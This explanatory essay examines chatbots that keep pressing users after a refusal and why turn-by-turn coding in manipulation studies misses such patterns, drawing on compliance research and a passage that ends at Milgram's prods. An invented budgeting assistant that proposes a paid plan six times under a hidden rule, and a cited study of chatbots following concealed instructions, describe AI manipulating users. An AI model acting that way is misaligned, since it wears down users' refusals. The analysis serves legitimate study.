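# Persistent pressure by AI systems and why turn-by-turn coding of manipulation misses it

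## What persistent pressure is and how manipulation by chatbots is coded

Persistent pressure means repeating, rephrasing or returning to a request after the other person has declined it. Children do this to parents, and fundraisers do it to donors. Chatbots can do it too, with almost no effort per attempt and for as long as the user keeps coming back. Researchers who study manipulation by chatbots often code conversations, which means dividing them into pieces and giving each piece a label from a fixed list. This works well for lies and threats, which usually appear in a single message, but it can miss persistent pressure because a sixth request may look exactly like the first.

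### Persuasion, manipulation and pressure

Legitimate persuasion gives a person reasons and lets them weigh those reasons themselves. Most definitions of manipulation describe some way of getting around this process. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) collects several. For Wilkinson, manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. For Raz, it perverts the way someone reaches decisions or adopts goals. Sunstein sets a lower bar, counting an influence as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Susser and his co-authors, writing about online settings, look for influence that is hidden and that exploits weak points in decision making. Faraoni adopts both elements, as does *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that follow concealed instructions.

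Shen and colleagues also separate the question of whether an influence is manipulation from the question of whether it is wrong. For example, a chatbot secretly instructed to steer lonely users back towards their friends might be manipulative and still do them good. In their scheme, the seriousness depends on how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the step, and how much power the other side has.

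Persistent pressure fits these definitions awkwardly. Repeating a request does not hide it, but a person who gives in at the sixth request because they are tired of saying no may not have heard any new reason to agree. The term does not imply that the conduct is wrong. It applies as much to a medication reminder that returns after the patient dismisses it as to a repeated sales pitch. Interface design researchers call a similar pattern in apps "nagging".

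Within such a sequence, a *re-ask* is a request for something the user has already declined, in whatever wording. *Escalation* is a series of requests or claims in which each goes a little further than the last, such as an offer of a free trial, then a month's subscription, then a year's. Either can occur without the other. Someone who repeats the same declined request ten times never escalates. A seller who leads a willing customer from the trial to the year's subscription does escalate, but the series contains no re-ask if the customer never refuses.

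### Fogg's persistent computers

The idea that machines have an advantage in persistence goes back to B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford University. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) coined the title word for the study of computers as persuasive technologies. One of his examples was a handheld organiser that would motivate college students to use their money wisely. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to change what people do, feel or think, and argued that an attempt requires intent. Because machines have no intentions, he argued that a computer's intent comes from the people who design it, give it to someone else, or adopt it to change their own habits. In the same paper, he warned researchers against comparing computers with other sources of persuasion, which he thought unproductive because too many things differ at once for the result to generalise.

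Five years later, Fogg made such a comparison himself. The introduction to his *Persuasive Technology* (2003) lists six advantages of computers over human persuaders. The first is "Computers Are Persistent", followed by anonymity, the ability to handle large volumes of data, the use of many modalities, scale and ubiquity. The book describes computers as moving into roles that teachers, therapists and salespeople used to fill. Its chapter on ethics also lists persistence as a hazard, with "Computers Can Be Proactively Persistent" third among six concerns that Fogg considers unique to persuasive technology. These lists are not evidence of an effect, and experiments are needed to show whether asking again works on people.

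In *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, Fogg said he had believed until 2003 that the best human persuaders would always beat the best computers, but had since changed his mind for certain contexts. He also described websites that record which strategy works on each customer and use that record, a "persuasion profile", later. This ability is different from persistence, but the two combine easily. A system that keeps asking also learns which way of asking gets a response, if someone has built it to keep the record.

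The wording of repeated requests has changed most since 2003. Software of that period mostly repeated itself in the same words. A registration reminder, for example, put up the same box each time, and users learned to close it unread. A language model can write a new sentence each time and tie it to whatever the user has just said. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several related advantages that AI systems have over human persuaders. They have "unlimited social stamina", lack the reputational concerns that restrain people, and often cost less per contact. They can also produce many candidate replies and send the most persuasive. Faraoni, too, writes of AI-driven systems pushing "tirelessly" towards a chosen result, but he has in mind systems that profile each user and rearrange what the user sees, neither of which is needed to repeat a request.

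There is good evidence that AI systems can persuade people, and some evidence that the effect fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI system fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 at follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A persuader whose effect fades has an obvious reason to try again, and software can easily do so. But these figures don't show what effect a second request has after a refusal.

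Rewording also makes repetition harder to find. A text search will find a reminder that appears six times word for word, but not six differently worded requests for the same thing, because somebody has to judge that they are equivalent.

### A budgeting assistant that asks six times

In an invented example, a user opens a budgeting assistant three times in a month. Each visit is a *session*, or continuous conversation, and each message by either party is a *turn*. The assistant takes four turns per session. If we number only the assistant's turns, they run from 1 to 4 in the first session, 5 to 8 in the second and 9 to 12 in the third. The assistant helps with the budget at every turn and also proposes a paid plan at every even-numbered turn.

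At turn 2 the chatbot writes: "You're typing in transactions from three accounts. The paid plan imports them automatically for £6 a month. Would you like it?" The user says no, because the point is to spend less. At turn 6, in the second session, it writes: "Last week's groceries are missing from this total. On the paid plan, which is £6 a month, the bank feed would have filled them in. Shall I switch it on?" At turn 12 it writes: "These limits depend on the figures behind them. With the paid plan your accounts update themselves, at £6 a month. Do you want to add it?" The user declines the proposals at turns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and accepts at turn 12.

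Everything the assistant writes is true. It is polite, states the price openly, and never invents a deadline or hints that the user is bad with money. After each refusal, it keeps helping as before. It makes its first request in turn 2 and repeats it five times, in turns 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The requests don't escalate, since the plan and the price stay the same.

A defender of the assistant could make several arguments. The user was free to refuse and did so five times without penalty. The typing may have become a nuisance by the third session, which would be a good reason to buy a product that removes it. In a 1998 paper, Fogg judged questionable technologies by listing who gains and who loses. That method gives no reason to condemn anyone here, because the company gains a subscriber and the user gets a working feature at the advertised price.

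The case against the assistant starts with the reason the user gave for refusing at turn 2, which no later proposal answered. All six proposals make the same argument, that automatic import saves typing, so the sixth gave the user no new reason to accept, though the user may have had less patience by then. The hidden element in Susser's definition may be the rule behind the offers, which is to propose the plan at every second turn regardless of the answer. The user sees each offer but not this rule, and someone who knew it might have told the assistant to stop.

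The two readings differ over why the user said yes, which the transcript does not show. Intent does not settle the question either. In Fogg's scheme, the assistant inherits one intent from the user, who adopted it to spend less, and another from the company, if the company built it to sell subscriptions. But a company might train a model to win subscriptions without anyone deciding that it should make six requests, and Fogg's categories, which date from 1998, are of limited help with conduct that emerges from training.

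That leaves a double question. What, if anything, is wrong with this sequence, and which record of it would show that?

### How a coding study works

A coding study turns conversations into numbers. The researchers choose the annotation unit, write a codebook, label the text, measure how well the annotators agree, and count the labels. Each step can keep or lose the pattern in the budgeting case.

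The *annotation unit* is the stretch of text that receives one label: a turn, an episode of several turns, a conversation or a user's whole history. *Turn-level coding* labels every turn separately, while *conversation-level coding* gives one label or score to a whole conversation. The annotator can be a person or a language model. Shen and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o score 1,035 complete conversations, using prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation and assessing persuasion. Some of the scales ran from 1 to 5, and others offered only yes or no.

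The *observation window* is how much of the interaction the annotator or automated judge gets to see, and it is chosen separately from the unit being labelled. In Shen and colleagues' study, participants exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with the chatbot in one conversation, so even a judge with the complete text saw no second or third visit. In the budgeting case, suppose the unit stays the single turn and only the window varies. Turn 8 looks like an offer when read alone, but an annotator who reads the whole second session can see that it is a re-ask, because the user declined the same plan at turn 6. To that annotator, turn 6 still looks like a first request. Across all twelve turns, an annotator would find no re-asks by reading single messages, three by reading one session at a time (turns 4, 8 and 12), and all five by reading the full history. Turn-by-turn labelling hides the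 repetition only if the annotator also reads turn by turn or the codebook has no label for a re-ask.

The *codebook* is the list of categories, definitions and rules that annotators follow. In studies of manipulation, many of the categories are *tactics*, named ways of influencing someone, such as flattery or false urgency. The rules matter most in borderline cases, and a category for re-asks would have many. Does "maybe later" count as declining? If the user turns down the paid plan and the assistant then offers a free week of it, is that the same request? What if the user brings the plan up again and the assistant only answers? Without a written rule, two careful annotators will decide such cases differently.

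Researchers usually have two or more annotators independently label at least part of the material. Disagreements on a practice batch show where the rules are vague, and the researchers revise the codebook before the main round. The choice of material also matters, because a film scene, for example, is unlikely to show repeated pressure over three visits to a budgeting app. The earlier datasets that Shen and colleagues review draw on sources including film dialogue, court transcripts, reality television and conversations written by language models.

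Then comes *inter-annotator agreement*: how far independent annotators give the same labels, once one allows for luck. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, and an example shows why researchers bother with it. Two annotators read 100 assistant turns, and each marks 10 of them as pressure. Only five of those turns are the same. They therefore agree on five turns with pressure and 85 without, which makes 90 out of 100 and sounds impressive. But both annotators say "no pressure" nine times out of ten, so they would often agree even if they scattered their labels at random. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa asks what share of the remaining distance they covered:

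kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Here the annotators' kappa was below 0.5, although their raw agreement was 90%. Raw agreement overstates reliability most when a category is rare. Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, makes a similar correction and can handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

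A high kappa means that the annotators apply the categories alike. It does not mean that the categories cover what matters. Give two annotators the budgeting transcript and a codebook of flattery, false urgency, threats and false claims, and each of them will write "none" twelve times. They agree completely, and they are right. (For these twelve turns alone kappa has no value, as it happens, because chance agreement is also 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. In a larger sample the twelve turns would simply add to the agreement.)

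With that codebook, the budgeting assistant scores zero tactics in twelve turns. If the researchers add a category for commercial offers, it scores six. But six users who each received two messages, one of them with an offer, would also produce six offers in twelve turns, and none of those users would have had to refuse twice. To tell the two situations apart, the researchers have to record who received each request, what the assistant asked for, and whether that person had already said no.

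## When asking again raises the chance of agreement

Suppose every request has the same chance p of success, whatever came before it. The user then refuses one request with probability 1 − p, and refuses n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one yes in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 5%, the chance of getting at least one agreement is 26.5% after six requests (the number in the budgeting example) and 64% after twenty. A company may think a 64% chance is worth generating twenty sentences of text, even if it thinks 5% is a poor return on one offer.

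How much repeated asking helps depends on how a refusal changes p. Now suppose that each refusal halves p, so the second request has a 2.5% chance of success and the third 1.25%. Six requests then give about a 9.5% chance of agreement, and no number of requests can raise it above 10%, because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never adds up to more than 10. Three requests already reach 8.5%, so the other seventeen of the twenty would add little.

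A group's success rate may not show how repeated requests affect each user. Suppose that ten of 100 users have an even chance of agreeing at each request, and the other ninety will never agree. About five users agree to the first request and two or three more to the second, and the total can never pass ten. The success rate roughly halves each time, although no user has become harder to persuade. A falling rate therefore doesn't prove that refusing makes people harder to persuade, and a 5% average on the first request doesn't mean that 64% of users will agree within twenty requests, as would be expected if every user had a 5% chance of agreeing each time.

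### What people do after a first refusal

People who ask for favours expect someone who has refused once to be less likely to agree to a second request. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014) had 19 Stanford students each ask 15 strangers to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter. People in an earlier survey had rated the two favours as about equally large. The students predicted that 18% of those who refused the questionnaire would agree to post the letter. 43% did, whereas 33% of strangers had agreed to the questionnaire. The researchers think that saying no twice is uncomfortable, and that people who ask for help overlook this discomfort.

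The experiment only approximates a re-ask, since the letter was a different favour. No group of strangers heard only the second request, so the letter may have been easier to agree to, especially for people already walking towards the post office. Newark and colleagues suggest that asking for nearly the same thing again may seem rude and so make refusing easier.

Survey organisations go back to people who refused and make the same request again, a practice they call refusal conversion. *Refusal conversion* (Voorpostel, 2019) gives yearly results for the Swiss Household Panel, which has followed households in Switzerland since 1999. Between 2005 and 2015, interviewers who went back to refusing households got 23% to 69% of them to complete the first form, depending on the year. The panel chooses whom to approach again, which may help explain why these rates are so much higher than 5%. About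 80% of refusing households enter the procedure. The panel usually leaves alone anyone who refused in writing or by calling its hotline, and fieldwork managers sometimes also spare households that were clearly annoyed. The interviewers who go back are experienced and have extra training. Fieldwork agencies also separate "soft" refusals, where the person is busy at the time, from "hard" ones, where the person wants no further contact. Voorpostel recommends going back after a soft refusal but never after a hard one.

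Organ donation is a case with a longer gap between requests. *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) reports an experiment in which Massachusetts residents could change their real status on the state's donor registry. Of those who were not on it, 27.1% signed up, while fewer than 1% of registered donors withdrew. Everyone in the laboratory part of the study had been asked before, according to a radio report on WWNO (2015). But their earlier answers may have been years old, and some people may have skipped the question without deciding against registering.

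So people who refuse a request often agree to it later, particularly if they refused because of timing or if someone else asks in another setting. But the budgeting assistant's user refused because they were trying to spend less, and the same assistant kept proposing the same plan. These studies also stop at about the second request, so they provide very little evidence about the effect of a sixth.

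### When refusing costs more than agreeing

The formula treats agreement as a matter of luck and leaves out the user's reasons, one of which may be the prospect of further requests. Let n now stand for the number of further requests the user expects, c for the cost of refusing one of them (the interruption, the awkwardness), and L for the loss from agreeing to something unwanted. If a yes would end the requests, the user gains by giving in once

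n × c > L.

If each further request costs the user c = $0.50 and agreeing costs L = $5, ten more requests cost as much as agreeing, so the user does better to agree if they expect eleven or more. The user's opinion of the product doesn't have to change, since agreeing is still a loss. The seller doesn't need a better argument, as long as the user believes the requests will continue.

Economists have tried to estimate c. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) ran a door-to-door fundraiser in which some households got a flyer beforehand with the exact time of the visit, so that they could avoid it. They estimate that saying no in person cost people $3.80 when the charity was from their own state and $1.40 when it was not. According to a report on WRVO (2014), a quarter fewer people answered the door when they had warning,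 and donations fell by nearly half when households could tick a box to opt out. Refusing four expected requests at $1.40 each outweighs a loss of $5, as does refusing two at $3.80.

Refusing a chatbot may well be less of a burden than refusing a person on the doorstep, and field trials with AI callers are a better place to look for the difference. But the burden probably doesn't drop to zero. Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, estimate that a charity's e-mail reminder caused each recipient $2.35 worth of annoyance, guilt and lost time, although nobody was standing there waiting for an answer. That figure measures the burden of receiving a message, whether or not the recipient gives. The charity also keeps writing to people who donate, so giving in would not have stopped the messages. The inequality applies only where a yes stops the requests, as it would with a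 subscription that the user can buy only once.

In game theory this is a version of the war of attrition, a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith first formulated. Two players want the same prize, and both keep losing something for as long as the contest lasts. Whoever holds out longer takes the prize, but both bear their losses. A player who loses nothing by waiting has no reason to concede. An opponent who knows this does best to concede at once or stay out of the contest, because they can't win by waiting.

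On this reasoning the user in the budgeting example behaved oddly. Someone who knew that the assistant would propose the plan at every second turn for ever, and who meant to give in eventually, would have saved five refusals by accepting at turn 2. Refusing five times and then accepting makes sense if the user's expectations changed along the way. At turn 2 it was natural to assume that a no would settle the matter. By turn 10 the user had good evidence that it wouldn't, and n had risen from zero to some large number. The failed requests would then have contributed to the sale by teaching the user what to expect. (The user may also just have come to want the plan.)

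### Leaving instead of giving in

So far the user could only keep refusing or agree, but most users can also leave. Suppose the free budgeting assistant is worth $3 to its user, so they lose that much by leaving. If they expect seven or more requests, they lose less by leaving than by refusing. They always lose less by leaving than by agreeing, which loses them $5, so they never give in. Persistence should therefore work best on people who would lose a lot by leaving, such as someone who has typed transactions from three accounts into the app.

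Asking again can also drive people away, which is a loss to the operator. In the first of two experiments by Damgaard and Gravert, the Danish charity DanChurchAid e-mailed 17,391 past donors in 2013 to ask for money. It assigned half of them to get a reminder a week later, with no new information, unless they had already given or unsubscribed. The reminder raised the share who gave from 0.35% to 0.53%, and the share who unsubscribed from 2.14% to 3.67%. That is 16 more donors and 132 more people unsubscribing. The rise in donations is borderline significant (p = 0.066), while the rise in unsubscribing is clearly significant. After the researchers subtracted the later donations that the charity lost from people who unsubscribed, the reminder brought in a net $0.18 per person. The reminder went to people who had not responded, rather than people who had refused, so it was not strictly a re-ask.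 People who had said no outright might have left in greater numbers.

The second experiment, run two years later with over 43,000 donors, comes closer to testing the inequality. Everyone got the same e-mail except for one sentence. The control group read that the charity usually writes once a month. Another group also read that it would write only once in the next three months, and 0.30% of them unsubscribed, compared with 0.49% of the control group. Both groups received the same request, so people seem to consider how many more requests to expect when they decide whether to unsubscribe.

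DellaVigna and colleagues suggest letting households opt out of the fundraiser's visit, because they estimate that it left the average household worse off. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a button that stops the offers but keeps the service running. It would remove the pressure in the inequality, because the user could reduce n to zero without incurring L or losing the service. An operator that measures only subscriptions sold has little reason to add such a button, because that figure doesn't include the annoyed customers who leave.

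### What repetition does to belief

The burden of refusing again explains why someone might agree without being persuaded. Repetition can also change what people think, though the psychological findings are mixed.

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes some of them with new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 608 people using four intervals between the lists: none, a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements got an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the effect appeared at every interval. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and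 found that the more often people had seen a statement, the truer they thought it.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary, pooling 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seem to be missing from this literature, and correcting for that gives an illusory truth effect of g = 0.37, a little over a third of a standard deviation. The comparison between exact and reworded repetition is especially relevant to a language model that never phrases a thing the same way twice. The effect was at least as large for reworded statements (g = 0.63) as for statements repeated word for word (g = 0.36), but the difference was not significant, and only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements.

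Ye and colleagues also found that the effect nearly disappeared (g = 0.10) when people had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, although that protection seems to fade after about two days. When people got some sign at the outset that a statement was false, repetition made it seem less true than a new statement (g = −0.18).

The illusory truth effect concerns statements, and a request is mostly a question. Repetition can make "The paid plan imports them automatically" seem truer, but "Would you like it?" is neither true nor false. Repetition also did not reliably make news headlines seem truer when they were phrased as questions. The user in the budgeting example never doubted that the import worked but didn't want to pay for it, and making the claim more believable doesn't answer that objection. The effect should raise p mainly when the user refused because they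 didn't believe the claim, as with a supplement whose benefits sounded made up the first time.

### Boredom and resistance

Repeated messages can also become less persuasive, an effect that advertisers call wear-out. In 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty studied it by playing people the same persuasive message one, three or five times in a row. They asked how far people agreed with it, which arguments they remembered and, in a second experiment, what they had been thinking. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of the study, reports that critical thoughts at first became less frequent with repetition, then more frequent. Cacioppo and Petty's explanation is that a few repetitions give people time to see an argument's merits, but more repetitions bore or irritate them, so they look for faults. The number of arguments people remembered was almost unrelated to how much their attitudes changed.

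On that account p would rise for a request or two and then fall. Later work makes the curve less regular. In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) varied the number of repetitions and how much the topic mattered to participants. Repetition made people examine the arguments more closely when the topic mattered to them, which increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, but made them less careful when it didn't. *Lessons learned*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed climate messages to 845 people. The effect depended on how they already felt about scientific authority.

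Someone who opens a budgeting app to spend less presumably cares about £6 a month. Hearing the same argument six times should make that person examine it more closely, so it needs to be good to persuade them. The danger is greater with trivial requests, such as permission to send notifications, which people don't think worth examining. Cacioppo and Petty also played an identical message each time, whereas a chatbot can vary its wording and its pretext. New wording might delay the tedium, but it would not make a weak argument stronger.

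The usual reason for expecting pressure to backfire is reactance, the urge to assert one's freedom when somebody seems to be limiting it. A user who answers the third request with "stop asking me" is showing reactance. The experimental evidence can be less straightforward. In a 2016 study by Nicolas Guéguen, summarised by the consultancy Irrational Labs, people were asked to donate to an organisation for children with health problems. With the ordinary wording, 25% gave, and when the request included the words "You will probably refuse, but", 39.1% gave. People may have resisted the prediction and proved it wrong by donating, or the phrase may have reminded them that they were free to refuse, which other studies have found to increase agreement. In either case, the effect came from a few words in a single request.

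This matters for the budgeting assistant, whose polite tone gives the user little to resist. A message containing "last chance" might well provoke more resistance than six courteous offers, even if the six try the user's patience more. Guéguen's result doesn't show how reactance builds over a series of re-asks, and it would be rash to rely on reactance to protect users from a polite system.

### Whether refusing uses up willpower

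When a user says yes to the sixth request, people usually explain it by saying the user was too worn down to refuse again. This fits a theory psychologists once held, called ego depletion, that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used it do worse at the next task that needs it. If refusing takes self-control, each refusal should make the next one harder.

The evidence for this has largely collapsed. Martin Hagger and his colleagues pooled the published experiments and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.62). But Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that another team found signs that small studies had inflated the result, and that team's corrected estimate was close to zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which did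 not find the effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also found no effect in data from Many Labs 3, another project that ran the same studies at many sites.

Some psychologists dispute what the failures prove. In the replication, participants crossed out the letter *e* in a text according to complicated rules. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the original task was demanding because people first got used to crossing out every *e* and then had to break the habit, a step this version left out. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that a later multi-site test settled nothing in either direction. They may be right that the theory has not been refuted. But if researchers can't agree on a laboratory task that depletes anyone, it is hard to claim that five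 polite refusals spread over a month depleted the budgeting user. The standard experiments also give people the second task straight after the first, while this user had days to recover between sessions.

People can still give in because they are sick of a request. The inequality explains this without assuming any loss of willpower, since even a user with perfect self-control has a reason to give in if they expect eleven more interruptions.

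### How tireless the software is

The software can keep asking because another request costs almost nothing to send. Damgaard and Gravert, writing about ordinary e-mail, expected reminders to become more common for this reason.

Even when asking again takes little effort, a system will persist only if it retains its aim. In a long conversation, a language model can lose track of an instruction that came early on. When a new session begins, the model has no access to the previous one unless the developer has stored a record and supplies it. Developers can also train a model to drop a subject once the user has declined it. In the terms of the war of attrition, such a model concedes even though it loses nothing by waiting.

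Forgetting can also produce more requests. If each session includes the instruction to offer the paid plan but no record of the user's refusals, the assistant will ask each time as though for the first time. The user has to refuse again, even though the assistant isn't trying to outlast them. The budgeting assistant could make its six requests with no memory of the conversation if the company's software counted the turns and added an instruction to mention the plan at every second one. Ordinary code would then be causing the persistence, and a new model trained to respect refusals might keep asking unless the code included those refusals in its input.

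## Requests that grow or shrink step by step

The budgeting assistant asks for the same thing all six times, but fundraisers and salespeople often change the size of the request. Some ask for a small favour and then a bigger one, which psychologists call *foot-in-the-door*. Others start with a request so large that almost everyone refuses it and then ask for less, which is called *door-in-the-face*. Neither technique needs a re-ask, because the person has agreed to the first request in foot-in-the-door and hasn't yet declined the second, smaller request in door-in-the-face. But both depend on order, so experiments on them can show how much an earlier request changes the answer to a later one.

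### Foot-in-the-door

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique in 1966. In one, they phoned women in California and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they phoned again and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in the woman's home listing every household product. More than half of the women who had answered the soap questions agreed, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who heard only the large request.

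*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that no later experiment has found as big an effect as the original. It also reports a repeat of that experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to agree in general.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of both techniques, found that they had small effects even under the best conditions. For foot-in-the-door, the correlation between hearing the small request first and agreeing to the large one was r = 0.17. If about half of all participants agree to the large request, that corresponds to 58.5% of those who heard the small request first and 41.5% of those who didn't. The technique also needed a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public service, so a company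 selling a budgeting plan can't assume it would get the same result.

The usual explanation is self-perception, the idea that people work out what they are like partly by watching what they do. A woman who has answered questions about soap may come to think of herself as someone who helps with surveys. If so, a more demanding first favour should work better, because it is stronger evidence of a helpful character. The meta-analysis did not find this. The effect did depend on whether people got an incentive for the first favour, which fits the theory, since someone given an incentive has less reason to see themselves as helpful. The paper still concludes that the theory is seriously flawed. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, adds conformity, consistency, attributions, commitment and reactance, and argues that the combined effects of all these processes explain the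 results. He may be right, but reactance should make people less likely to agree, and a theory that includes processes with opposite effects can fit almost any result after the fact.

The delay between the requests seems to matter little. Freedman and Fraser waited three days, and the 1984 meta-analysis found no relation between delay and effectiveness. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the delay and the requester. After participants had agreed to a small request, they heard the larger one either at once or two days later, from the same person or a different one. In three of the four combinations, they agreed to it more often than a control group that heard only the larger request, so the technique worked at least once after a two-day delay and at least once with a new requester. A chatbot could therefore make the small request in one session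 and the large one in the next, and an annotator who reads one session at a time would never see the two requests together.

### Door-in-the-face

In 1975, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had researchers ask 72 students on the Arizona State University campus to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. The researchers first asked some students to do much more, spending two hours a week for at least two years working with a boy or girl at a detention home, and asked about the zoo trip after they refused. Other students heard only the zoo request, and a third group first heard a different request about as large as the zoo trip.

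Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the 1975 experiment in Germany (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021). They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne and asked them the same questions as in the original (*Do social psychology findings persist over time*, Society for Personality and Social Psychology). A reader copied the results of both experiments from the journal article into *27 Matching Annotations* (Hypothes.is, 2021).

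| What people heard before the zoo request | Agreed in Arizona | Agreed in Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| A very large request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Another request of similar size | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The Arizona study had 72 students in three groups, so its difference of about 21 percentage points comes to roughly five people. Before starting in Cologne, Genschow and colleagues calculated that they needed 395 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. They did detect one, but the difference between the first and last rows is only moderately strong evidence (p = 0.034).

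The replication left out anyone who accepted the very large request, since those people had not refused anything. This probably made the effect look smaller, because it removed the most willing people from one group and left similar people in the others. The sample was mostly female students and included only passers-by who stopped to talk. The study is the only replication of the 1975 paper listed in FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

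Cialdini's explanation was that people return concessions. The requester seems to make one by asking for less, so the other person feels they should make one too, by agreeing. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) used a scene between Blondie and her husband Dagwood to point out a complication. Blondie asks to keep a hat, a dress and a pair of shoes, and when Dagwood refuses, she asks to keep only the hat, which was all she wanted. She has apparently made a concession, but she has also asked for something cheaper, and the hat may simply seem inexpensive after the dress and the shoes.

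Researchers can separate the two explanations by having a different person make the smaller request, which keeps the contrast in size but removes the concession. When Cialdini and his colleagues tried this in another experiment, the advantage disappeared, which favours the concessions explanation. Other findings are harder to reconcile with it. Tusing and Dillard found in 2000 that participants were more likely to see the exchange as a request for help than as bargaining, and Fern, Monroe and Avila had found in an earlier meta-analysis that bigger concessions did not produce proportionally bigger effects. Some researchers think people feel a duty to help a good cause and agree to the second request to fulfil it. Whichever explanation is right, it is unclear how strongly people would feel such an obligation towards software, which gives up nothing when it offers a cheaper plan.

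The table also bears on Newark and colleagues' idea that people find it uncomfortable to refuse twice. If that discomfort were enough, a second request of the same size should have done well, but in Cologne it did slightly worse than the zoo request alone. (Some people in that group may have agreed to the first request, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The average effect across experiments is small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found r = 0.14 across 89 comparisons for agreeing to a request and r = 0.08 across 53 comparisons for carrying it out. If about half of all participants comply, this means 57% agree with the technique and 43% without it, while 54% and 46% carry out the request. In an earlier meta-analysis with fewer comparisons, the effect on behaviour was not distinguishable from zero. A student who agrees to visit the zoo can still stay at home,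 but a user who says yes to a chatbot may buy the product at that moment, so it isn't clear which average would apply to that user.

Timing matters more for door-in-the-face than for foot-in-the-door. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that door-in-the-face worked only when the second request followed soon after the first. A chatbot would have to make both requests in the same session, so an annotator who reads the whole session should be able to see both.

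### The same message in both groups

The zoo request was the same whether or not anything came before it. Call that message m and the earlier conversation h. In Cologne, the effect of the earlier conversation was

P(yes | m, h = refused a large request) − P(yes | m, h = nothing) = 51.3% − 37.9% = 13.4 percentage points.

An annotator who sees only the zoo request has to label it from m alone, perhaps as "polite request", "appeal to charity" or no category at all. Because m is the same in both groups, the same rule gives it the same label in both, so the label can't explain why the groups agreed to the request at different rates. A more detailed codebook or higher agreement between annotators wouldn't change this.

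Suppose three users each receive the budgeting assistant's proposal at turn 4: "The paid plan imports your transactions automatically for £6 a month. Would you like it?" The first user refused a plan at £30 a month at turn 2, so the proposal completes a door-in-the-face sequence. The second agreed to a free trial of the import feature at turn 2, so it completes a foot-in-the-door sequence. The third has not heard any offer before, so it is an ordinary offer. All three messages get the same label under a codebook with a category for commercial offers.

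Annotators can label the earlier message as well, and a list of labels in order, together with the user's answers, would preserve the sequence. But researchers often add up the labels before analysing them, so a small request followed by a large one produces the same totals as a large request followed by a small one. A study that matched each label to the answer it received would find that very large requests hardly ever succeed, but would miss their effect on how the user answers the next request.

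In *To comply or not comply* (1975), callers asked 30 people to answer eight questions by telephone, which nearly anyone would do, and asked 32 others to answer fifty, which nearly everyone would refuse. Both groups then got a second call asking them to answer thirty questions for a different sponsor. An annotator would need a record of the first call to code the second one properly, even though the sponsors were different.

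The argument depends on the experimenter deciding who hears which first request. In ordinary chat logs, users who agreed to a free trial may have been more interested in the product from the start, so they might have bought the plan anyway. For the same reason, the first request in a foot-in-the-door experiment has to be one that almost everybody accepts. Otherwise the researchers would be comparing helpful people with people in general. An annotator can find the sequence of requests in a log, but needs an experiment to learn whether it changed the user's answer.

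### Milgram's prods

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which he began at Yale University in 1961, come closer to persistent pressure, because the experimenter asked again for exactly what the participant had refused to do. He told participants to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage one step each time. The other person was an actor, and the shocks were fake. When a participant objected, the experimenter had four scripted replies, or prods, to use in order:

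1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

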